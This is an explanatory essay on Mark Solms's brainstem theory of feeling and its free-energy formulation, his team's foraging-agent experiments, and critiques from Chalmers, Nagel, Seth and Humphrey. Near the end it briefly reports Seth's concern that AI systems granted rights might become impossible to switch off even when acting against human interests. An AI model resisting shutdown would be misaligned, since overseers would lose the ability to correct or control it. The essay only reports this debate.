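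Solms and Friston also tried to link coma and feeling to a single site. They wrote in 2018 that the smallest lesion causing coma lay in the periaqueductal grey, where stimulation produces the most intense feelings known. A year later, Solms placed that lesion in or near the parabrachial nuclei, lower down in the pons. The sites linked to coma and feeling are still in neighbouring parts of the brainstem, but they no longer match as closely.

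Patients with damage to specific parts of the cortex provide better evidence against some rival theories. Some theorists hold that feeling emotions depends on the insula, a fold of cortex deep in each hemisphere, and others that it depends on the prefrontal lobes. People who have lost either area in both hemispheres still report feelings, often stronger ones than before. So neither area seems to be essential, although these patients still have much of their other cortex.

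Solms's remaining evidence is less specific. Drugs for depression and psychosis act on chemicals that brainstem cells release, but those cells send fibres throughout the cortex, so the drugs might change feeling in either place. He also cites a 2000 brain-scanning study led by Antonio Damasio, in which the upper brainstem was most active when people felt intense emotions, while parts of the cortex became less active. The study also found activity in the insula and the cingulate cortex.

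The evidence makes it reasonable to think that some feeling can survive without most of the cortex, but Solms goes too far in calling the case for feeling in the brainstem "overwhelming". His description of the brainstem as primitive adds little support. As SelfAwarePatterns' *Mark Solms’ theory of consciousness* (2021) points out, the forebrain also appeared very early in vertebrate evolution, and even fish have one.

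### What Friston added

Solms had located feeling in the brainstem but had not explained what it does. Damasio had proposed that feelings register whether the body's condition is getting better or worse. Solms wanted to know exactly how this related to homeostasis, which keeps bodily quantities such as temperature within survivable limits. The same brainstem region is central to both homeostasis and arousal, and Friston had a general mathematical account of homeostasis.

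Friston's account starts from the fact that things tend to become disordered. A living thing lasts only if it stays within a narrow range of states. A person's core temperature, for example, must stay between about 36.5 and 37.5°C. The system also needs a boundary, which Friston calls a Markov blanket. The surroundings affect the system through the blanket's sensory states, and the system affects the surroundings through its active states. The system has no other access to what lies outside, so it must infer what is there from its sensory states. For a nervous system, "outside" includes the rest of the body.

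The system therefore needs a model that predicts what it will sense. It then acts to bring about the sensations it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty, which Friston calls active inference. Free energy measures how badly the model predicts what the system senses. It is not a fuel, despite the name, and systems that persist keep it low. If errors follow a bell curve, and with constants left out, Solms gives the formula as:

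F = ½(e · ω · e − log ω), where e = φ(M) − ψ(Q)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example: a person overheating |
|---|---|---|
| F | Free energy | How badly the model fits the sensed temperature |
| e | Prediction error | The gap between sensed and predicted temperature |
| φ(M) | What the system senses (φ), which depends on its actions (M) | The sensed temperature, which falls if the person moves into the shade |
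| ψ(Q) | The sensation the model predicts (ψ), given its estimate of hidden conditions (Q) | A core temperature of about 37°C |
| ω | Precision, the confidence placed in a signal or prediction | How far the brain trusts the temperature signal |

Precision is the inverse of variance, so a signal that fluctuates a lot at random has low precision. Suppose the error is 2 and the precision is 1. Free energy is ½(4 − 0), or 2. The system can reduce it by acting to change what it senses, or by revising its estimate to improve the prediction. If either cuts the error to 1, free energy falls to 0.5. The system can also adjust the precision. Lowering it to 0.25 while the error stays at 2 reduces free energy to about 1.2. But the system can't minimize free energy by ignoring errors altogether, because the logarithmic term makes free energy rise without limit as precision approaches zero.

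Vital needs largely cannot be met by revising expectations. A person cannot survive by deciding that a body temperature of 42°C is normal. The body first sweats, which needs no consciousness. When sweating is not enough, the person has to do something, such as find shade, and may not know which action will work. Solms and Friston argue that feeling arises at this point. They identify feeling with the adjustment of precision and call it "felt uncertainty". People feel bad when they are moving away from the state they need and uncertainty is rising. They feel good when they are returning to that state, and the feeling stops once they reach it.

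In the *Précis*, Solms gives the example of someone trying to escape from a burning building full of carbon dioxide. Breathing is normally automatic, but this person has never been in the building and has no ready prediction about which way to turn. They decide whether to keep going by whether the feeling of suffocation gets better or worse as they move. High precision, or confidence, feels good in this example when it applies to the escape route and bad when it applies to the signal that oxygen is running out.

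Solms also tries to explain why feelings differ in kind. He writes that 5/10 of fear and 9/10 of sleepiness cannot be added up to 14/20 of total need, because the animal could then reduce the total by sleeping, which might get it killed. The brain has to keep the needs separate and rank them according to circumstances. Solms thinks this happens mainly in the periaqueductal grey, where the error signals converge, with the help of an adjacent map of the animal's surroundings. The animal feels only the need that ranks highest. The others are handled automatically, which is why a terrified person may wet themselves without noticing.

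This is a good argument for separate needs but a weaker one for feelings. A spreadsheet can keep fear and sleepiness in separate columns, and a program can rank them by context, without feeling anything. Solms says categories have to differ in quality, but spreadsheet columns differ only in their labels, and he does not show why an animal's brain needs more than that.

The formula does not separate felt from unfelt processes either. Solms and Friston acknowledge that precision applies to sight and hearing, where it is usually called attention, in exactly the same way as to hunger. They single out bodily signals because an animal cannot override its vital needs, which is a biological reason that the equation does not contain. Solms also accepts that minimising free energy does not by itself involve consciousness, since all living things do it and he does not think they are all conscious.

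The theory does better at explaining when people are conscious of something. It predicts that awareness fades as a task becomes predictable, as it does when people learn to drive or type. It also fits a 1953 experiment in which researchers held an image still on the retina and people stopped seeing it.

### Does the theory explain experience?

In 1995, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished the "easy" problems of consciousness from the hard one. The easy problems are to explain how the brain does things, such as telling red from green. The hard problem is to explain why this processing comes with any experience at all, when it could apparently go on "in the dark".

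Solms starts from dual-aspect monism, the position that brain and mind are two appearances of one process, and so rejects the idea that the brain produces the mind. Lightning does not cause thunder, he says, because an electrical discharge explains both. In the same way, an extended form of homeostasis should explain both what an observer sees in a brain and what its owner feels. But physicists can show how a discharge heats the air and makes it expand with a bang. Solms's theory does not similarly explain why a change in precision should feel like suffocation.

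His main answer is that Chalmers chose the wrong function. People can see and learn without being aware of it, so an explanation of sight will always leave out experience. Feeling is different because nobody can have a feeling without feeling it. It makes sense to ask why visual processing comes with experience, but Solms thinks it "perverse" to ask this about feeling.

The argument depends on two meanings of "feeling". If a feeling is by definition something felt, then an unfelt feeling is impossible, but so is a conscious sight that no one sees. If "feeling" means the job of tracking needs and choosing between actions, Chalmers's question of why that job involves experience remains. Solms and colleagues record him insisting that his claim rests on evidence and not on the meaning of a word. The evidence he gives, from lesions, children and stimulation, is about where feelings arise, whereas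 the hard problem is about why anything is felt.

A referee of the 2018 paper raised much the same objection: the theory defines consciousness by what it does, and the hard problem challenges theories of that kind. Solms and Friston replied in a footnote that experience is less separable from the function of feeling than from the function of sight. Even if that is true, it does not show that experience and the function of feeling are inseparable. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had already argued in *Reply to Jamie Wallace* (2009) that answers of this sort explain how and why we function but beg the question of why we feel.

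Solms concedes that an unconscious mechanism might have done the same job. In the *Précis*, he says the same is true of legs, which people have even though animals can get around in other ways. This answers a question about evolution, but Chalmers asks whether the very same mechanism could run without experience. An explanation of how legs push a body along also explains why the body moves, whereas a full account of precision and need still seems to leave open why any of it is felt.

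The Journal of Consciousness Studies published commentaries on *The Hidden Spring* in 2021. In *Reply to Commentaries*, Solms later recommended those by Nagel and the philosopher Daniel Dennett to another critic. Dennett had argued for decades that once science explains everything consciousness does, nothing remains to explain. On that view, Solms's theory is the right kind of answer. According to Psybertron's *Information Processing Illusion?*, Dennett's 2021 paper *The User Illusion of Consciousness* refers to Solms's work very positively.

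Solms takes his definition of consciousness from Nagel, but Nagel is harder for him to satisfy. In a 1974 passage reproduced in SelfAwarePatterns' *What does it mean to be “like something”?* (2022), Nagel accepts that conscious states cause behaviour and that people can describe them by their functions. He denies that such a description is complete, because it could also fit a robot that experienced nothing. Nagel is closer to Solms on the relation between mind and brain. *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem* (Nagel, 1998) argues that the link between them only looks accidental, and that the usual attempts to reduce one to the other are the wrong way to show it. Solms also looks for something deeper that underlies both, but free energy describes what a system does, and whether it can fill that role is an open question.

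Reviewers found *The Hidden Spring* more persuasive on feeling than on competing theories. The psychologist Charles Fernyhough (2021) called it bold and thorough but "occasionally infuriating", and complained that it dismisses the main competing theories in a single paragraph. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in NeuroBanter's *Mixed feelings about a hard problem* (2021), thought that the book's main message, that consciousness is bound up with being a living creature, stands on its own. Solms also notes that all known conscious things are alive, but he thinks the mechanism could work in a machine too, and the book ends by proposing to build such a machine.

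## The attempt to build an artificial agent that feels

The last chapter of *The Hidden Spring* asks what it would take to construct a conscious mind from scratch. Solms's reason for trying comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, who left a line on his blackboard when he died to the effect that he did not understand what he could not create. In a podcast interview published as PRISM's *Mark Solms* (2025), Solms applies this to his own theory. If feeling is an extended form of homeostasis, engineers should be able to build a machine that has it, and if they can't, the theory is wrong. (PRISM is the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines.)

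Feynman's maxim is easier to apply to a steam engine than to a mind, because anyone can see whether an engine runs. Nobody can observe another being's feelings, so Solms needs to build the machine and also find a way to tell whether it feels.

The Oppenheimer Memorial Trust, a South African charity, provided the first funding: R1.9 million, roughly US$100,000 at the time. *The matter of consciousness* (Bracher, 2023) announced the grant in February 2023, and the university publicised it again in August. The planned agent would have three conflicting needs: to find energy, avoid damage and recover through rest (Bracher and Tomes, 2023, *Esteemed Oppenheimer Memorial Trust grant for UCT Neuroscience Institute’s Mark Solms*). Conscium, a company that sells software for testing AI agents, later provided more funding. Solms advises both Conscium and PRISM.

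By 2025 the team had a virtual agent on a grid where the resources changed with four seasons. The agent could climb a hill to see which season it was. The team was also building a virtual-reality version for human volunteers, who could report what they felt while facing similar choices. Solms intends to put the design into a robot once the computational problems are solved.

### An agent with three needs

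The team's main published results come from a simpler world. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent survives better if it senses its most urgent need more clearly than its other needs. Solms was one of the paper's two senior authors.

The agent lives on a six-by-six grid with two squares of food and two of water. At each step it moves one square or stays put. Its food and water stores run from 5 (full) to 0 and lose one unit per step. The agent dies if either reaches 0. The third need, suffocation, builds up while the agent stands on water and eases elsewhere. It cannot kill the agent, but it makes staying on water less attractive. The agent survives a trial if it lasts 60 steps.

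The agent receives only noisy readings of its stores. Precision here means the probability that a reading is correct, a simpler measure than the inverse variance in Solms's earlier formula. The agent has a total precision of 2.60 to divide among four channels, one for each of its three needs and a dummy that carries no useful information. A "uniform" agent gives 0.65 to each channel, so each channel's readings are correct 65% of the time. An "attentive" agent gives 0.90 to the channel for the need it believes is most urgent and 0.567 to each of the others.

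The urgency of hunger or thirst is (5 − level)/5. Suppose the agent believes that its food store is at 2, its water store is at 1 and it is not suffocating. Hunger is then 0.6 and thirst is 0.8. The agent attends to thirst, so its thirst reading will be right 90% of the time and its hunger reading only 56.7% of the time. At the next step it updates its beliefs and recalculates the urgencies. When it is unsure of a level, it averages over the possibilities. If it thought levels 1 and 2 equally likely for water, thirst would count as 0.7.

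The agent chooses between plans by their expected free energy, which applies the idea of free energy to what the agent would sense if it followed a plan. The standard version has two parts, risk and ambiguity. Risk is the gap between the readings a plan would bring and the readings the agent prefers, which here are those of full stores. Ambiguity is how little the plan's readings would reveal about the true state of the body. An agent that keeps both low will pursue what it needs and favour informative observations.

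The paper's supplement corrects this description. The reported runs had no separate term for gaining information, and scored each plan only by how improbable its predicted readings were under the agent's preferences:

G(plan) = −Σ E[log P(reading | preferences)]

Each plan's score, G, is a sum over the channels and the three steps that the agent plans ahead, and lower scores are better. The agent picks a plan with a probability proportional to e^(−γG), where γ, the policy precision, sets how strictly it favours the best plan. The main text gives γ as 16, but the supplement gives 1 as the value used in the runs.

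To see how attention changes the choice, suppose the agent considers only thirst and has two plans, one that fills its water store and one that leaves it low. Its preferences give a probability of 0.5 to a "full" reading and 0.1 to each of the other five. If thirst has a precision of 0.90, the water plan scores 0.85 and the other 2.27, and the agent picks water about 80% of the time. At a precision of 0.567, the scores are 1.39 and 2.16, and it picks water 68% of the time. Attention makes the water plan more attractive because a full store is then more likely to produce a "full" reading. With γ at 16, the agent would pick water almost every time at either precision.

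### What the experiments found

Grimbly and colleagues ran each agent 32 times on each of 11 layouts, with 100 trials per run.

| Agent | How it used precision | Share of trials survived |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.90 on the most urgent need | 0.414 |
| Uniform | 0.65 on every channel | 0.199 |
| Reversed | 0.90 on the least urgent channel | 0.108 to 0.181 (95% interval) |
| Oracle | Planned with a true model of the world | About 0.66 |

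The reversed agent is the most useful comparison. It divided its budget just as unevenly as the attentive agent but did worse than the uniform one, so the benefit comes from aiming precision at the right need. But the "doubling" of survival depends on the mix of layouts, since every agent always died on the hardest ones and the uniform agent also always died on the middling ones. The absolute difference of 21.5 percentage points is a better guide. The team also left out a twelfth layout after seeing the uniform agent collapse on it, but including it gives a similar result, 0.378 against 0.174.

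On the easy layouts, an agent that always attended to hunger did as well as the attentive agent, which switched between needs. But when the more urgent need alternated between food and water, the attentive agent led by 23.5 points. When the team made the agents' starting assumptions so rigid that new readings could barely change them, the attentive agent survived about 90% of trials, compared with about 65% for agents that always attended to the same channel.

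Most of the benefit seems to come through planning. When the team withheld the sharpened signal from the planner but left it in perception, the agent lost about half of its advantage. On easy layouts, when they withheld it from perception but left it in the planner, the agent survived at least as well as the full version. A program might therefore do equally well by giving more weight to whichever store is lowest, without changing precision. Grimbly and colleagues name a comparison with such a program as the natural next experiment. The result would matter for Solms because his theory identifies feeling specifically with the adjustment of precision.

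The main text also reports that the attentive agent learned what its hunger readings meant about 2.4 times faster. In the supplement, however, the attentive agent was more accurate from the first trial (0.48 against 0.25) and reached a higher accuracy, but it did not learn distinctly faster, since both agents levelled off within about five trials.

The paper makes no claim about consciousness. It uses "attention" only to mean how the precision budget is divided, and the programmers wrote the rule that picks the need. The survival figures would be the same whether or not the agent felt anything.

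### How would anyone know?

A month later, in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) directly examined whether their agent feels. They could not ask the agent, because it has no language, so they turned to methods that scientists use with animals. In a straw poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, researchers on animal and artificial consciousness had chosen hedonic place preference as the most convincing single test.

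Zebrafish that receive food at one end of a tank come to spend more time there, which inherited feeding behaviour can explain. But they also come to prefer a place where they have received cocaine or morphine, although neither drug meets a bodily need. The obvious explanation is that the fish like how the drug feels.

For the artificial agent, the equivalent of cocaine is a signal that used to appear when a need was met but now appears even when it isn't. The agent would infer that its need was being met and keep returning to the signal until the real shortage grew too large for the signal to mask. Solms and colleagues predict this behaviour but report no experiment that measured it.

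They also say that passing the test would not settle whether the agent feels. A machine whose faulty sensor registered cocaine as food would also go back for more, with no uncertainty and no experience. For them, the mechanism behind the mistake is what matters, and they rely on the Markov blanket to provide it. Separate programs simulate the world and the agent's body and hold the true values. These programs send the agent a limited set of readings, and the agent sends back only an action, so its beliefs about its needs can be wrong.

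Solms and colleagues call these beliefs subjective because they belong to the agent's model, not to the facts. The agent also has several needs that it cannot trade against one another, and it is uncertain which need matters most and which plan will meet that need. They find it plausible that an agent feels this uncertainty if it adjusts the uncertainty as it acts. They conclude that the place preference test is unnecessary, because it would be enough to push the agent away from its preferred state and let it work out, under uncertainty, how it was doing.

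The argument is weakest where it moves from "subjective" meaning that something belongs to one system's model to "subjective" meaning felt. A phone's battery gauge can be wrong about the battery, and the phone will dim its screen based on that reading, but few people would say that the phone feels anything. Solms's other conditions exclude the phone, but they too are things that a program does, so Chalmers's question about why any of them should be felt still applies. Solms and colleagues report that Nagel accepted in 2021 that an "affective zombie", a creature with affect but no experience, is logically impossible. Someone would still have to show that the agent has affect and not just a calculation that resembles it.

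The two papers also fit together less well than they first appear to. Solms and colleagues say that their agent's uncertainty mainly drives it to seek information, and that their full system is more elaborate than the argument requires. Grimbly and colleagues switched off the information-gain term in their runs and held policy precision constant, so the survival results do not test the part of the design that Solms most closely connects with feeling.

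The test is weaker for a machine than for a fish. Fish, like people, have separate brain circuits for eating from hunger and eating for taste, and people report pleasure from eating for taste. The fish's behaviour adds to that evidence, but the agent has no shared anatomy to support the inference. In the 2025 interview, Solms wanted his colleagues to agree on a set of tests in advance, so that nobody could demand more once the agent had passed. Treating the mechanism as decisive will make agreement harder, because his critics dispute the mechanism.

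### Objections from biology and from the cortex

In October 2026, Anil Seth, the philosopher Ned Block and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi argued in Nature that intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience (*Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*). The neuroscientist Steve Fleming, who disagrees with parts of the article, writes in *Unconscious by default* (2026) that they also argue that computation may not be sufficient for consciousness, and that on some theories consciousness depends on what a system is made of. He quotes their conclusion that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious".

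Solms agrees with the argument about intelligence. He says that his agent is less intelligent than a zebrafish, but that this does not prevent it from feeling something. The other two arguments threaten his project, which currently consists entirely of computation on silicon.

A month before the Nature article, Solms and colleagues published a reply to Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. They point out that Seth grounds feeling in active inference and the free energy principle, which do not depend on any particular material. They also quote his concession that physically embodied robots could have real needs for energy and an intact structure. Solms and colleagues say that such needs would make the robots "artificially alive" and conscious on Seth's own account.

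The concession does not apply to the present agent, whose food is a number in a program and whose death starts another trial. Simulated hunger also fails to meet the standard Solms described to PRISM, that a feeling machine must have "actual needs", such as a power supply and a safe temperature. He could answer that a brain also works only with the signals it receives, so a simulated body might serve as well as a real one. But this is true only if the right computation is enough for feeling, which Seth rejects.

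A robot would come closer, but Seth adds that it would still lack autopoiesis, the process by which living things continually produce their own parts. Solms and colleagues reply that Friston proved in 2013 that autopoiesis can be engineered too. Friston's demonstration was a computer simulation, so it leaves the same question open.

Fleming's criticism of the Nature article gives Solms some support. Fleming objects that the article defines intelligence as performing any function, so anything a machine did would count as intelligence and never as evidence of consciousness. Solms holds that feeling is a function, so under that definition nothing an artificial agent did could count as evidence that it feels. Fleming also thinks engineers might be able to reproduce the relevant biology in a computer if biologists identified it.

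The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey objects from a position closer to Solms's own. Conscium scheduled a debate between the two for 3 November 2026, and its *Can We Make AIs Sentient* explains where they differ. Like Solms, Humphrey puts feeling above thinking, but he regards phenomenal experience as a function of the cortex. He thinks it evolved late, in social animals that needed a developed sense of self, and he limits it to mammals and birds. On this view, zebrafish that seek out cocaine would feel nothing, and neither would an agent with needs but no developed self.

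Solms answers cortical theories in general with evidence about the brainstem, especially the emotional responses of children born with little or no cortex. That evidence gives some reason to doubt Humphrey's account of where feeling arises, but it does not show that needs and uncertainty are enough to produce feeling in a machine, which has neither a cortex nor a brainstem.

### Ethics, risk and the forecast

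Solms does not think that language models feel. They lack nearly all the features he considers necessary, beginning with needs of their own. Unlike his agent, which can die from a false inference, a language model does not depend on correct answers to survive. Solms told PRISM that this view must be the consensus in the field, but Fleming describes otherwise excellent scientists and philosophers who say that today's AI is probably conscious.

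Solms takes the possible suffering of artificial agents seriously and wants rules for this research like those for research on animals. In about 2023 his team held a workshop with the bioethicists at the university's Neuroscience Institute, who he says were "terrified" by the work. He considered the work elementary and their alarm premature. When an interviewer asked whether the bioethicists had since calmed down, he replied that his team had become more careful about who it spoke to. He added that the university's ethics committees oversee the research.

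According to Solms, once an agent reaches the agreed milestones, everyone concerned would have to decide what researchers may do to it. But an agent might feel something before it passed any test. In the survival experiments, the uniform agent died in about 28,000 of its 35,200 trials. Nobody claims that it suffered, yet Solms and colleagues write that their own agent registers a wrong inference about its needs as "distressing feelings". If they are right, the rules for treating such agents should be in place before testing begins.

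Complexity Digest's *The illusion of conscious AI* (2025) summarises Seth's warning against deliberately creating artificial consciousness when so little is known about what it would take. In Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he adds that people who give AI systems rights may be unable to turn them off, even when the systems act against human interests.

Solms replies that if someone can build a feeling machine, someone will, so responsible scientists should build one first. He says that he trusts his own ethical compass but concedes that this may not persuade anyone else. He contrasts pure scientists like himself with people who would exploit such machines for money, although one of his project's funders is a company. Any rival could make the same argument for going first, so it is a better argument for common rules than for trusting any particular team.

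Solms sees little danger to people from an agent as simple as his, but accepts that the same design could be dangerous in a much more intelligent one. Calum Chace, one of the interviewers, suggested that a conscious superintelligence might be safer because it could feel empathy. Solms was unconvinced, pointing to what intelligent and conscious humans do to each other and to other animals. He also does not want to put feeling machines to work, which he says sounds like slavery. He sees the benefit of the research as understanding what consciousness is.

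In September 2025, Solms said he expected his agent to pass some of the core tests within three to five years, or between 2028 and 2030. If it didn't, he would think the team had taken a wrong turn. He and his colleague Jonathan Shock were still drawing up the list of tests, and the deadline will mean little until other researchers have accepted the list.
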